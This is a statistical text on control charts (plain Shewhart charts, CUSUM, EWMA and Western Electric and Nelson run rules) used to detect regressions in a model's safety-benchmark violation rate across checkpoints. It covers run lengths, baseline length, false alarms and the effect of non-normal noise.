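The chapter compares average run lengths for shifts of different sizes, assuming normal noise, a known mean and standard deviation, and both upper and lower control limits. The second column gives each shift as a violation rate on the 400-prompt benchmark.

| Shift in standard deviations | Violation rate | Plain chart | CUSUM | EWMA, λ = 0.2 | EWMA, λ = 0.4 |
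|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 370 | 465 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 2.35% | 155 | 38 | 40 | 58 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 12.7 |
| 2 | 3.4% | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 5.5% | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The CUSUM and the first EWMA need about ten scores to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while the plain chart needs 44, even though it gives more false alarms. A developer who tests a checkpoint every week would detect the shift in about two and a half months with either of the first two charts and in about ten months with the plain chart. A developer who tests only releases could take years to collect even ten scores.

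The plain chart detects shifts of three standard deviations or more at least as quickly as the others. Raising λ to 0.4 gives recent scores more weight, which makes the EWMA faster on large shifts and slower on small ones. It also reduces the averaging, so the EWMA becomes more sensitive to non-normal noise.

The table assumes the shift is present from the first score. Zwetsloot and colleagues consider it more informative to test charts on shifts that begin later. If an EWMA has drifted below the baseline by then, the higher scores first have to bring it back up.

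The figures also assume that the shift persists. If each checkpoint is trained from the previous one, damage from a bad batch of data may carry over, and evidence of it can accumulate across scores. If the developer discards the bad checkpoint and returns to earlier weights, the shift affects only one score, and a plain chart has the best chance of detecting it.

Zwetsloot and colleagues support the common recommendation to run a plain chart alongside a CUSUM or EWMA. Together, the two charts produce somewhat more false alarms than either does alone. The joint in-control ARL of the plain chart and the CUSUM would be about 206 if their false alarms never coincided. Some do coincide, so the actual ARL is somewhat longer.

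After a developer repairs a regression, the next few scores need closer scrutiny because the repair may have failed. The chapter describes a head start, in which the CUSUM begins at half its limit (here 7) instead of zero. This shortens the average delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 scores to 6.4 and lowers the in-control ARL only from 465 to 430.

### Two teams, one process

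All of these run lengths are calculated as if the baseline estimates were exact. Suppose two teams monitor identical models with a true violation rate of 2%, and each has eight baseline checkpoints. The first team's counts average 7 and the second team's average 9. Each average is one standard error from the true mean of 8, so about one team in six would get an average of 7 or lower, and about one in six would get 9 or higher.

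Both teams draw p-charts with three-sigma limits. The first team's limit is 14.9, so its chart raises an alarm at 15, and its true average run length (ARL) is 62. The second team's limit is 17.9, so its chart raises an alarm at 18, and its true ARL is about 700. Neither team can tell from its baseline whether its chart has the short ARL or the long one.

*A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) distinguishes the ARL of the chart a team has from the average ARL over all the baselines the team might have collected. The first determines the team's workload. For an individuals chart, it varies even more than in the example because the team estimates the spread as well as the mean. The next table shows approximate calculated figures for independent normal scores, with an upper limit three estimated standard deviations above the estimated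 mean. The intended ARL is 741.

| Baseline scores | True ARL in the lowest tenth of charts | True ARL in the highest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 21 or less | more than 100,000 |
| 25 | 80 or less | 12,000 or more |
| 50 | 150 or less | 5,000 or more |
| 100 | 230 or less | 2,700 or more |

A team in the last column hasn't been lucky. Its limit is so high that it will also miss many regressions.

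The average over baselines hides this problem because a few very large values dominate it. Knoth (2021), in *Controlling the EWMA S² control chart false alarm behavior*, discusses published results for an EWMA that monitors spread, with limits set so that the in-control ARL averaged 370. The chart took an average of 13.1 samples to detect a 20% rise in the standard deviation when the spread was estimated from ten baseline samples, and 22.6 when the true spread was known. Detection was faster with the estimated spread because the designers had tightened the limits to keep the average at 370 despite the few charts that almost never signal, which also made early false alarms much more likely.

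Knoth proposes limiting the probability of a false alarm within the number of points the user plans to plot, for example to 25% within 1,000 points. A developer could likewise limit the chance of a false alarm over the next 50 checkpoints, which would be easier to explain to colleagues than an average run length (ARL).

### How long should the baseline be?

According to the textbook chapter, NIST's standard advice is to estimate the spread from 25 groups of four or five measurements. In the chapter's 10,000 simulations of such baselines, the estimate was below the true standard deviation half the time and below 90% of it one time in ten. Underestimating the spread by 10% puts a three-sigma limit at 2.7 true standard deviations, which reduces the one-sided ARL, the average number of points until a false alarm, from 741 to 288. These baselines contain at least 100 measurements, and most developers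 have far fewer checkpoints. However, the worked example in NIST's *Individuals Control Charts* sets its limits from only ten batches.

Other simulations differ on how serious the problem is. *Estimated Phase II Weibull control chart for monitoring times between events* (2025) tested baselines of 30 to 8,000 observations. At least half of the charts had an average run length (ARL) below the intended 370, and the average ARL came close to 370 only with more than 5,000 observations.

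*An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) reports a milder effect. With 25 baseline samples, the chart's average run length (ARL) was between about 24 and 31, against a target of 30, and the paper recommends at least 100 samples when the target must be met. But counting stops at the end of each short production run, which limits how much charts that almost never signal can raise the average. Zwetsloot and colleagues conclude that matching the performance of a chart with known parameters generally requires "impractically large" baselines.

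A team can instead widen the limits. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) describes how to make the intended ARL hold for a chosen proportion of baselines, say 90%. In the bootstrap, the team treats the observed baseline as the true process, simulates many baselines from it, and calculates how much each one's limits must change to reach the target ARL. The team then uses a limit wide enough for 90% of them.

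In the textbook chapter's example, with a baseline of 100 observations, the EWMA multiplier rises from 2.938 to 3.384. According to the chapter, this slows detection only slightly. Knoth objects that guaranteed limits are often quite wide, which delays detection. Baseline length may explain much of the disagreement, since the limits have to widen more when the baseline has fewer scores.

If its limits are estimated from eight scores, an individuals chart needs a multiplier of about 5.2 instead of the usual 3 to have a 90% chance of reaching an average run length (ARL) of at least 741 (calculated for normal noise). With an estimated mean of exactly 8 violations and a standard deviation of exactly 2.8, that multiplier would put the alarm at 23 violations. The chart would then have about a 5% chance of catching a doubled violation rate at the first checkpoint, compared with 43% for the alarm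 at 17 that a multiplier of 3 gives. For an ARL of 52, the multiplier would be about 3.7, still above the usual 3.

A chart with memory does not solve the problem either, because it accumulates the error in the baseline mean with each new score. There is about an 8% chance that a mean estimated from eight baseline scores is at least half a standard deviation too low. If it is too low by half a standard deviation, an unchanged model's scores appear to have shifted up by that amount. According to the table of detection delays, a CUSUM would then raise a false alarm after 38 scores on average instead of 465, and the plain chart would do so after 155 instead of 370.

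A developer with eight earlier checkpoints should start with the p-chart, provided that repeated runs show no large departure from binomial noise. The chart requires estimating only one quantity, and the eight baseline runs contain 3,200 answers to estimate it from. On the normal approximation, 80% of teams using such a chart would have a true average run length (ARL) between about 100 and 9,000. An individuals chart would need roughly 25 to 30 scores to have the same uncertainty.

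Scoring saved checkpoints from earlier training runs can lengthen the baseline in the meantime. The developer can also decide in advance to recalculate the limits once, say after 25 scores, if those scores look stable, and treat the limits as provisional until then. On the eight counts used here, the p-chart raises an alarm at 17 and the individuals chart at 19, so a count of 17 or 18 is a good reason to rerun the evaluation before looking for a cause.

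## What do run rules add, and how many false alarms do they cause?

A plain chart tests each score separately, so on average it needs 44 scores to detect a rise of one standard deviation. Run rules shorten that delay by also raising an alarm on patterns across several successive scores, but each rule adds false alarms. Unlike a CUSUM or EWMA, run rules need no running calculation, and anyone can check them by looking at the plot.

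### The Western Electric rules and Nelson's version

Western Electric, the manufacturing arm of the Bell telephone system, published four rules in a 1956 handbook so that its workers and engineers would all read charts the same way. The chart raises an alarm when any of these happens:

1. One point is more than three standard deviations from the baseline mean.
2. At least two of three successive points are more than two standard deviations from the mean, on the same side.
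3. At least four of five successive points are more than one standard deviation from the mean, on the same side.
4. Eight successive points are on the same side of the mean.

Rule 1 is the ordinary control limit and catches a jump, such as a fine-tuning run that doubles the violation rate. Rule 2 is for medium shifts, and rules 3 and 4 are for small, lasting shifts. If the expected number of violations on the 400-prompt benchmark rose from 8 to 11, a single count would rarely exceed 16.4, but four out of five counts would soon exceed 10.8.

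Someone coding a run rule can easily leave out "at least", so that a two-of-three rule signals only when exactly two of three points are high. *On the Performance of Different Control Charting Rules* (Riaz, Mehmood and Does, 2011) shows the effect of this error on a chart for variance. The chance of a signal was 44% when the variance doubled but only 0.4% when it grew tenfold, because all three points were then usually high.

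In 1984 the statistician Lloyd Nelson published a set of eight tests. He kept the first three Western Electric rules and lengthened the run in the fourth from eight points to nine. He also added four patterns:

- six successive points, each higher than the one before, or each lower;
- fourteen successive points that alternate up and down;
- fifteen successive points within one standard deviation of the mean;
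- eight successive points that are all more than one standard deviation from the mean, with some on each side.

The first of these tests is meant to catch a trend. The alternating pattern suggests two alternating sources, which on a safety benchmark could be two judge servers with slightly different settings. The fifteen-point test can show that the limits are too wide. If a developer uses the binomial standard deviation of 2.8 violations but the actual standard deviation with fixed prompts is only 2.19, the chance that a given fifteen points all stay within one assumed standard deviation is about 3.4%, compared with 0.33% when the estimate is right. Both figures assume a normal distribution.

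### The chance that one window fits a rule

For normal noise with a known mean and standard deviation, the binomial formula gives the chance of each Western Electric pattern. A score is more than two standard deviations above the mean with probability *p* = 0.02275. The probability that at least two of three scores are that high is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 0.00153, and doubling this to include the lower side gives 0.31%. For rule 3, *p* is 0.1587 and the one-sided probability is 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵. For rule 4, the probability is (½)⁸ on each side.

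| Rule | Chance that a given window fits, both sides |
|---|---|
| 1: one point beyond three standard deviations | 0.27% |
| 2: two of three beyond two | 0.31% |
| 3: four of five beyond one | 0.55% |
| 4: eight on one side | 0.78% |

These add up to 1.91%, but the average wait for the first false alarm is much longer than the 52 checkpoints this implies, because successive windows share most of their points. If points 1 to 8 are all above the mean, points 2 to 9 have an even chance of all being above it too. Windows that fit rule 4 therefore come in clusters, two per cluster on average, and the wait for the first alarm depends on how often a new cluster begins. A chart that uses only rule 4 has an in-control average run length (ARL) of 255, rather than the 128 obtained from 1/0.0078.

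Overlapping windows can also make a rule look more sensitive than it is. Riaz and colleagues tested a one-of-two rule, which signals if either of the last two points is outside the limits, after widening the limits so that each window had a 0.27% chance of a false signal. On Shewhart's electrical insulation data, they counted 13 signals, compared with 10 for the plain chart. But two of the points flagged by the plain chart fell inside the wider limits, and most of the others were counted twice because each belonged to two windows.

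### Champ and Woodall's method

*Exact Results for Shewhart Control Charts with Supplementary Runs Rules* (Champ and Woodall, 1987) handles the overlap by treating the chart as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. Each state records the part of the recent past that could still contribute to an alarm.

Take rules 1 and 2 on the upper side only. A new score is more than three standard deviations above the mean with probability 0.00135, which raises an alarm at once. It is between two and three above with probability *b* = 0.02140, and lower than that with probability *q* = 0.97725. Call a score between two and three "high". If there has been no alarm, the chart must be in one of three states:

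- State 0: neither of the last two scores was high.
- State 1: the latest score was high.
- State 2: the score before the latest was high, but the latest was not.

Let *E*₀, *E*₁ and *E*₂ be the mean number of further scores until an alarm from each state. Plotting the next score always counts as one. From state 0, a high score leads to state 1 and a lower one leaves the chart in state 0. From state 1 or state 2, a second high score completes the pattern and raises an alarm, so only a lower score prolongs the wait. This gives three equations:

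*E*₀ = 1 + *qE*₀ + *bE*₁

*E*₁ = 1 + *qE*₂

*E*₂ = 1 + *qE*₀

Substituting the third into the second, and the result into the first, gives

*E*₀ = [1 + *b*(1 + *q*)]/(1 − *q* − *bq*²) = 451.

Rule 1 alone has a one-sided ARL of 741, and adding the second rule shortens it by about 290 checkpoints. Applying both rules to the lower side as well roughly halves the remaining ARL. Knoth's documentation for the R function *xshewhartrunsrules.arl* reproduces a table from Champ and Woodall's paper that gives the exact two-sided figure as 225.44. Durtka (2018), in *Simulation Study of Average Run Lengths in Statistical Process Control*, got 217.5 from 1,000 simulated series. The gap of 7.9 is about 1.1 times the simulation's standard error, so chance can easily account for it.

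More rules require more states, because rule 3 depends on up to four earlier scores and rule 4 on up to seven, but the equations have the same form. To find how quickly the chart detects a regression, the developer recalculates the probabilities with a higher mean and solves the equations again.

### All four rules together

Most accounts give the in-control ARL of the four Western Electric rules as 91.75 and credit the figure to Champ and Woodall. *New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications* (Antzoulakos and Rakitzis, 2010) gives 94.75 in the text and 94.57 in a table. It cites tables by A. C. Palm for both, so at least one of the two must be wrong. Extending the chain above to all four rules on the upper side gives an ARL of about 183. Applying the rules on both sides roughly halves this to 92, which supports Champ and Woodall's figure.

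The next table shows what each rule adds to rule 1. The run lengths are from Champ and Woodall, except in the last row. The 9.2 is from Antzoulakos and Rakitzis, and the last column is calculated.

| Rules in use | In-control ARL | ARL after a rise of one standard deviation | Chance of a false alarm in 30 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 370 | 43.9 | 8% |
| 1 and 2 | 225 | 20.0 | 12% |
| 1 and 3 | 166 | 12.7 | 16% |
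| 1 and 4 | 153 | 14.6 | 16% |
| All four | 92 | 9.2 | 26% |

Using all four rules cuts the detection delay from 44 checkpoints to 9, but much of that gain comes from accepting more false alarms. A plain chart with its limits moved in from 3 to 2.55 standard deviations has the same in-control ARL as the four rules (92) and detects the same rise in 16 checkpoints (calculated). The patterns account only for the improvement from 16 to 9.

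Rule 3 is the best single addition for a shift of this size. It detects the rise sooner than rule 4 and causes slightly fewer false alarms. Rule 4 is faster only for very small shifts, such as 0.4 standard deviations, where adding it gives an ARL of 60, compared with 64 for rule 3. When all four rules are in use, rule 4 causes about a third of the false alarms (calculated), so it is the first to drop.

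The percentages in the last column are lower than you might expect from an ARL of 92, because rule 4 can't raise an alarm until the eighth checkpoint. Over 100 checkpoints, the chance of at least one false alarm is 24% with rule 1 alone and about 66% with all four rules.

In 1991 Walker, Philpot and Clement simulated eight run tests on independent normal scores from a process that never changed. They found that false signals can be fairly frequent, particularly with more tests and more plotted points. Riaz and colleagues cite a similar finding by Does and Schriever that using every rule at once makes the in-control run length too short to be practical.

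Nelson's own figures sound more reassuring, as summarised in *Interpreting Standard Tests for Special Causes* (1999), part of SAS's documentation for its statistics software. He recommended using four tests routinely, namely the three-standard-deviation limit, the nine-point run, the trend test and the alternating test. He put the combined chance of a false signal from these four tests at less than one in a hundred, or two in a hundred with the two-of-three and four-of-five tests added.

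The window probabilities for those first four tests add up to 1.4%, but counting each streak only once gives about 0.87% per checkpoint, consistent with Nelson's figure. At that rate, a false alarm would occur about every 115 checkpoints. Nelson warned that the probabilities assume normal, independent scores and are not very accurate, and he described the tests as "simply practical rules for action".

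### When only a worse score matters

A developer who wants an alarm only for regressions can drop the lower half of every rule. On the 400-prompt benchmark, with a mean of 8 violations and a standard deviation of 2.8, the one-sided rules become:

1. one count of 17 or more;
2. at least two of three successive counts of 14 or more;
3. at least four of five successive counts of 11 or more;
4. eight successive counts of 9 or more.

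With only the upper rules and normal noise, the in-control ARL is about 183, and the chance of a false alarm in 30 checkpoints is about 14%, compared with 4% for rule 1 alone. These figures will differ somewhat for whole-number counts. The upper rules detect a rise barely more slowly than both sides together, since the lower rules almost never signal when scores have gone up. The SAS program *ARL With Supplementary Run Rules* applies Champ and Woodall's method to any set of rules, and it takes the upper and lower rules separately, so a one-sided set is no harder to evaluate.

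The ten counts used earlier to compare the CUSUM and EWMA were 9, 6, 8, 12, 10, 13, 11, 14, 13 and 12, with the violation rate rising after the third. No count reaches 17, and only one reaches 14, so rules 1 and 2 raise no alarm. At checkpoint 8, four of the last five counts are 11 or more, so rule 3 raises an alarm. The EWMA also signalled at checkpoint 8, and the CUSUM one checkpoint later. Rule 4 could not raise an alarm until checkpoint 11 at the earliest, because the third count was 8, which isn't above the mean.

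### The trend rule

Many software packages offer Nelson's trend test, which flags a run of scores that steadily rise or steadily fall. The original Western Electric rules had no such test, according to an article in the trade magazine Quality Digest about how to count the points. Nelson and some users require six points, while others require six successive rises or falls, which take seven points. If nothing has changed, every order of the scores is equally likely, so six points all rise or all fall with probability 2/720, or 0.28%. For seven points the probability is 2/5,040, or 0.04%.

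The more serious criticism is that the test hardly responds to a real trend. Suppose the expected score worsens by 0.1 standard deviations per checkpoint, or 0.28 violations on the benchmark. The noise in the difference between two neighbouring scores has a standard deviation 1.41 times that of a single score, so such a small drift rarely changes which one is higher. The drift raises the chance that a given six consecutive scores are in rising order from 0.14% to only about 0.31% (calculated).

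The ordinary rules detect steady drift much better than the trend test because they compare scores with the baseline, and drift keeps widening that gap. Knoth's *xDshewhartrunsrules.arl* reproduces run lengths under steady drift that Aerne, Champ and Rigdon published in 1991. For charts with an in-control ARL of about 465, a drift of 0.1 standard deviations per checkpoint takes 19.1 checkpoints on average to detect with a plain chart and 15.5 with the four-of-five rule added. The first 19 checkpoints contain only 14 windows of six, so the trend test would have at most about a 4% chance of signalling in that time. At a steeper drift of 0.56 standard deviations per checkpoint, the plain chart signals after about five checkpoints on average, while the trend test needs six before it can signal.

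Adding the trend test to a plain chart would nearly halve the in-control ARL, from 370 to about 200 (calculated), while improving detection very little. A commenter on the Quality Digest article defends the test because services often measure performance weekly or monthly and can't wait for eight points on one side of the mean before they act. A developer who tests one version a month has the same problem, but a chart that accumulates evidence can also signal without eight such points.

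### The case for a CUSUM instead

A CUSUM with the textbook settings detects a rise of one standard deviation in 10.4 checkpoints on average. The four Western Electric rules detect it in 9.2, but they give a false alarm every 92 checkpoints on average, compared with every 465 for the CUSUM. With its limit lowered from 5 to 3.4 standard deviations, the CUSUM has about the same false alarm rate as the rules and detects the rise in about 7 checkpoints (calculated). On the benchmark, this lowers the limit from 14 to 9.5, and the CUSUM for the ten example counts would signal at checkpoint 8, the same checkpoint as rule 3.

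The CUSUM is also easier to set to a chosen false-alarm rate, because its limit is a single number. With run rules, the usual approach is to multiply all the limits by a common factor. But rule 4 depends only on which side of the mean the points fall, so widening the limits doesn't reduce its false alarms. According to Knoth's documentation, no such factor can raise the in-control ARL of rules 1 and 4 together above 255.

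Some designs replace the set of run rules with a single adjustable one. Antzoulakos and Rakitzis propose a rule that signals when three points fall beyond a line on one side of the mean, provided that at most two other points come between them and that these lie between the line and the mean. With the line at 1.05 standard deviations, the rule nearly matches the four Western Electric rules at the same in-control ARL, taking 9.3 checkpoints to detect a one-standard-deviation rise. With the line at 1.36, the in-control ARL is 370 and detection takes 15.5 checkpoints. This is much faster than the plain chart's 43.9 but slower than the CUSUM, which also gives fewer false alarms. Quesenberry, in *On Properties of Q-Charts for Variables*, found a similar ranking for a related family of charts. The single-point rule generally had poor sensitivity, four-of-five was a good all-round test, and the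 EWMA and CUSUM were the most sensitive.

A team can keep rule 1 alongside the CUSUM to catch large jumps and still have an in-control ARL of at least 206, more than twice that of the four rules. A team that can maintain a short script has little reason to use the full Western Electric set. A team that reads its chart by eye would do better with rules 1 and 3, which have an in-control ARL of about 330 when applied only to the upper side.

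The team should choose its rules before looking at the scores, as Analyse-it's manual page *Shewhart control chart rules* also advises, because someone who can choose among eight patterns after seeing the plot will often find one that fits. Running several charts multiplies the false alarms from any set of rules. With one-sided charts for 16 independent policy areas, the average wait for the first false alarm is about 47 checkpoints with rule 1 alone and about 15 with all four rules (calculated for normal noise).

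## What happens to false alarms when the noise is not normal?

A chart with three-sigma limits raises an alarm when a score falls more than three standard deviations from the mean. For an unchanged model, the usual false alarm rate of 0.27% holds only if the noise is normally distributed. Under other distributions the rate can be very different, even when the mean and standard deviation are the same.

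The noise in safety scores could be non-normal in several ways. A violation rate near zero has more room to rise than to fall, which skews its noise towards high values. If the server occasionally fails during a run, most scores stay close together but a few land far away, a pattern called heavy tails. If two judges of different strictness take turns, the scores may cluster around two levels.

### Five kinds of noise, one limit

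The next table compares the normal distribution with four others. Laplace noise has a sharp peak and heavy tails. Student's t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom looks much like a normal curve, but its tails fall off more slowly. In exponential noise, the lowest values are the most common and a long tail stretches upwards. Uniform noise is equally likely to take any value within a fixed range. All the figures are calculated. The first three columns assume that the developer knows the true mean and standard deviation. The last assumes that the developer has a long baseline and estimates the spread from moving ranges, as on an individuals chart.

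| Noise | Beyond either limit | Beyond the upper limit | ARL, upper limit only | Beyond either limit, spread from moving ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.27% | 0.135% | 741 | 0.27% |
| Laplace | 1.4% | 0.72% | 139 | 1.9% |
| t, 4 degrees of freedom | 1.3% | 0.66% | 151 | 1.7% |
| Exponential | 1.8% | 1.8% | 55 | 2.6% |
| Uniform | 0% | 0% | no false alarms | 0% |

For exponential noise, the standard deviation equals the mean, so the upper limit, three standard deviations above the mean, is four times the mean. An exponential value exceeds *x* times its mean with probability e⁻ˣ, so the false alarm probability is e⁻⁴ = 1.8%. Every false alarm is on the high side, because the lower limit is negative and exponential values can't be. For Laplace noise, the two-sided probability is e^(−3√2) = 1.4%. Uniform noise never goes further than √3 = 1.73 standard deviations from its mean, so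 it can't reach either limit.

Skewed noise increases false alarms by a larger factor for someone who watches only for regressions. Exponential noise gives about seven times as many false alarms as normal noise on a chart with two limits, and nearly 14 times as many on a chart with only the upper limit.

Moving ranges make the problem worse because the constant 1.128, which converts the average moving range into a standard deviation, is correct only for normal noise. Two independent exponential scores differ by exactly one standard deviation on average, so dividing by 1.128 underestimates the spread by 11%. This lowers the limit from 4 to 3.66 times the mean and raises the false-alarm probability to 2.6%. Joel Smith reported the same figure in a comment on Donald Wheeler's article *Do You Have Leptokurtophobia?* (2009). He simulated 10,000 scores of each kind, set limits from moving ranges,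 and counted 0.21% false alarms for normal data and 2.6% for highly skewed data.

### What changes for each run rule

Heavy tails raise the false-alarm rate of some run rules and lower it for others. If a few extreme scores account for much of the variance, the other scores must lie closer to the mean than they would under normal noise with the same standard deviation. Under Laplace noise, 12.2% of scores are more than one standard deviation above the mean, compared with 15.9% under normal noise. A rule that counts moderately high scores therefore gives fewer false alarms.

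The calculated chance that a given window fits each Western Electric rule, counting both sides, is:

| Rule | Normal | Laplace | t, 4 degrees | Exponential | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one beyond three standard deviations | 0.27% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 1.8% | 0% |
| 2: two of three beyond two | 0.31% | 0.51% | 0.33% | 0.72% | 0% |
| 3: four of five beyond one | 0.55% | 0.20% | 0.16% | 0.15% | 1.7% |
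| 4: eight on one side of the mean | 0.78% | 0.78% | 0.78% | 2.6% | 0.78% |

Rule 3's false alarm rate changes in the opposite direction from rule 1's in every column. Compared with normal noise, rule 3 gives fewer false alarms under heavy-tailed or exponential noise and three times as many under uniform noise, which never sets off rule 1.

Rule 4 depends only on the chance that a score is above the mean. For any symmetric distribution that chance is one half, however heavy the tails. An exponential score falls below its mean with probability 1 − e⁻¹ = 63%, so the chance that eight in a row do is 0.63⁸ = 2.5%. Runs of eight above the mean add another 0.03%. With rule 4 alone, the in-control ARL falls from 255 for symmetric scores to 102 for exponential ones.

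Almost all of those extra alarms would be false reports of improvement. If a developer uses only the upper half of rule 4, exponential noise instead lengthens the in-control ARL from 510 to about 4,700. The rule then gives almost no false alarms, but it is also slow to detect a small regression.

Using the median as the centre line restores the intended probability of 0.78%, because half of all scores lie on each side of the median. For exponential noise, the median is 0.31 standard deviations below the mean. But the developer has to estimate the median too. With 25 baseline scores, the share of future scores above the estimated median has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. If that share is 60%, the chance that eight given scores all fall above the line is 1.7% instead of 0.39%.

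Durtka simulated rules 1 and 2 together on averages of five values. The in-control ARL was 123 for Laplace noise, 183 for lognormal noise (which is skewed to the right) and 386 for uniform noise, compared with the exact 225 for normal noise. Averaging had already reduced the effect of the non-normal noise. For single Laplace scores, the calculated ARL is 70 with rule 1 alone, and adding rule 2 lowers it only slightly, to about 62.

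The lognormal figure of 183 comes from noise that is only mildly skewed. Durtka's program used a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives a skewness of 0.6. The standard lognormal distribution, which many other studies use, has a skewness of 6.2, and exponential noise has a skewness of 2.

The chart took about the same time to detect larger shifts under every type of noise. When the average rose by one standard error, it signalled after 18 to 21 samples in all four cases. In these simulations, the shape of the noise mainly affected how often the chart signalled when the process had changed little or not at all.

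### Averages become normal slowly in the tails

A violation rate is an average over hundreds of prompts, so by the central limit theorem its noise is approximately normal if the results for different prompts are independent. The theorem doesn't apply to a shift shared by a whole run, such as a stricter judge, and adding prompts doesn't change the shape of that noise's distribution. To make this noise closer to normal, the developer would have to average several runs, spaced far enough apart for the judge's strictness to vary independently.

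Averaging a handful of runs reduces false alarms but can still leave the rate well above the intended one. In *The x-bar control chart under non-normality*, Schoonhoven and Does (2010) simulated charts of averages of six values, with limits estimated from 20 baseline groups and adjusted to give a false-alarm rate of 0.27% under normal noise. With the best of the five estimates of spread they tested, the rate was 0.88% for the t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom and 1.0% for exponential noise. Those rates are lower than the 1.3% and 1.8% for single scores, but more than three times the intended rate. They also cite an earlier result by Schilling and Nelson that averaging at least four values keeps the rate at 1.4% or less.

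The false alarm rate depended heavily on how spread was estimated. The pooled standard deviation performed best. The interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the data, performed worst, with false alarm rates of 1.7% and 1.8% for the same two distributions. Outliers barely affect the interquartile range, so limits based on it are too narrow for the outliers that will appear in future data.

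Huberts, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2018), in *The performance of X̄ control charts for large non-normally distributed datasets*, averaged up to 1,000 values at a time. For each combination they simulated 10,000 baselines, with the limits adjusted so that the ARL under normal noise would average 370 across baselines. With 100 averages in each baseline, the results were:

| Distribution of single values | Average of 5 | Average of 30 | Average of 100 | Average of 1,000 |
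|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 375 | 366 | 369 | 372 |
| t, 10 degrees of freedom | 246 | 340 | 364 | 365 |
| Chi-squared, 5 degrees (skewed) | 170 | 302 | 348 | 369 |
| t, 4 degrees of freedom | 119 | 209 | 279 | 357 |
| Standard lognormal | 64 | 89 | 131 | 288 |

When the values were moderately non-normal, averaging 100 of them was enough to keep false alarms close to the intended rate. When the values were lognormal, even averages of 1,000 gave false alarms about 30% more often than intended.

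The central limit theorem helps least in the tails because its errors there are large relative to the probabilities it approximates. The average of 100 exponential values looks almost perfectly normal on a histogram, but its chance of being more than two standard deviations above the mean is 2.8%, compared with 2.3% for a normal distribution, a ratio of 1.2. Beyond three standard deviations the chance is 0.28% compared with 0.135%, a ratio of 2, and beyond four the ratio is about 5. For skewed values, the relative error grows roughly with the cube of the distance from the mean but shrinks only with the square root of the number of values averaged. This matters more for control charts, which work at three standard deviations, than for most statistical tests, which work at around two, where the approximation is still good.

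For the same reason, the error depends on how rare the developer wants false alarms to be. With averages of 1,000 lognormal values, Huberts and colleagues found an ARL of 92 when the target was 100, but only 646 when it was 1,000.

A longer baseline doesn't solve this problem and can make it more visible. In another design, Huberts and colleagues set the limits so that under normal noise only 10% of charts would have an ARL below 370. They then charted averages of 50 values from the t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. With 30 averages in the baseline, 17% of charts had an ARL below 370, and with 200 averages, 40% did. Short baselines need wider limits to allow for estimation error, and the extra width also compensated for the heavy tails. Longer baselines led to narrower limits, which compensated less.

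### An EWMA with a small weight is less sensitive

The EWMA averages across successive checkpoints, so it benefits from the same theorem without extra runs. Once it has settled, its variance equals that of a plain average of (2 − λ)/λ scores, which is 9 for λ = 0.2, 19 for λ = 0.1 and 39 for λ = 0.05.

In *Robustness of the EWMA Control Chart to Non-Normality* (1999), Borror, Montgomery and Runger found that non-normal data shorten the in-control ARL of the individuals chart, but the ARL of a suitably designed EWMA chart stays reasonably close to its intended value. They calculated run lengths with a Markov chain, using t distributions with 4 to 50 degrees of freedom for heavy tails and gamma distributions, which include the exponential, for skew. Montgomery later called the EWMA "almost a perfectly nonparametric (distribution-free) procedure" in his textbook.

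*Robustness of the EWMA control chart for individual observations* (Human, Kritzinger and Chakraborti, 2011) tested that description on the same three designs, using 16 distributions and 200,000 simulated series for each case. The added distributions included "contaminated" noise, in which 95% of scores come from one normal distribution and 5% from another with the same mean but a standard deviation five or ten times as large. They also included noise with two equal peaks, separated by four times the standard deviation of each peak. In the next table, the first column gives calculated values for a plain three-sigma chart, and the others give simulated in-control ARLs when the mean and standard deviation are known.

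| Noise | Plain chart | EWMA, λ = 0.2 | EWMA, λ = 0.1 | EWMA, λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 370 | 371 | 371 | 372 |
| t, 4 degrees of freedom | 76 | 189 | 275 | 345 |
| Exponential | 55 | 162 | 274 | 370 |
| Contaminated, 5 times | 54 | 110 | 183 | 281 |
| Contaminated, 10 times | 43 | 79 | 131 | 221 |
| Two equal peaks | about 800,000 | 345,246 | 18,268 | 5,043 |

For the t and gamma families, the simulations confirm the finding of Borror and colleagues. With λ = 0.05, exponential noise has practically no effect on the false-alarm rate. *Robustness of DEWMA versus EWMA Control Charts to Non-Normal Processes* (Alkahtani, 2013) reports nearly the same values at λ = 0.1 and 0.2 and also covers larger weights. At λ = 0.5, the in-control ARL for exponential noise fell to 77, not much better than a plain chart's. Alkahtani also tried averaging the scores twice, which made almost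 no difference.

Contaminated noise causes extra false alarms at every weight. With λ = 0.05, a single score about eight standard deviations out sets off the alarm even if the EWMA was at the baseline mean. Such a score practically never occurs under normal noise, but in the ten-times case it occurs about once in 390 scores (calculated). Contaminated noise plausibly describes a safety benchmark whose harness usually works but occasionally fails. Developers who can detect failed runs from the logs should rerun them before charting the scores, because no λ in the table fully protects against them.

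Noise with two peaks gives almost no false alarms (an ARL of 5,043) because it inflates the standard deviation without producing extreme scores. This widens the limits, so the chart also misses real regressions. If the two peaks come from using two judges, the developer would do better to use one judge than to adjust the chart.

Human and colleagues also estimated the limits from baselines of 50 or 100 scores. With contaminated noise, every combination they tried gave more false alarms than intended. In one of the worst cases, with a baseline of 50 and the spread estimated from moving ranges, even the EWMA with λ = 0.05 had an in-control ARL 80% below its target of 370. They warn against relying on the EWMA when the shape of the noise is unknown and outliers are a concern, but they don't recommend giving it up.

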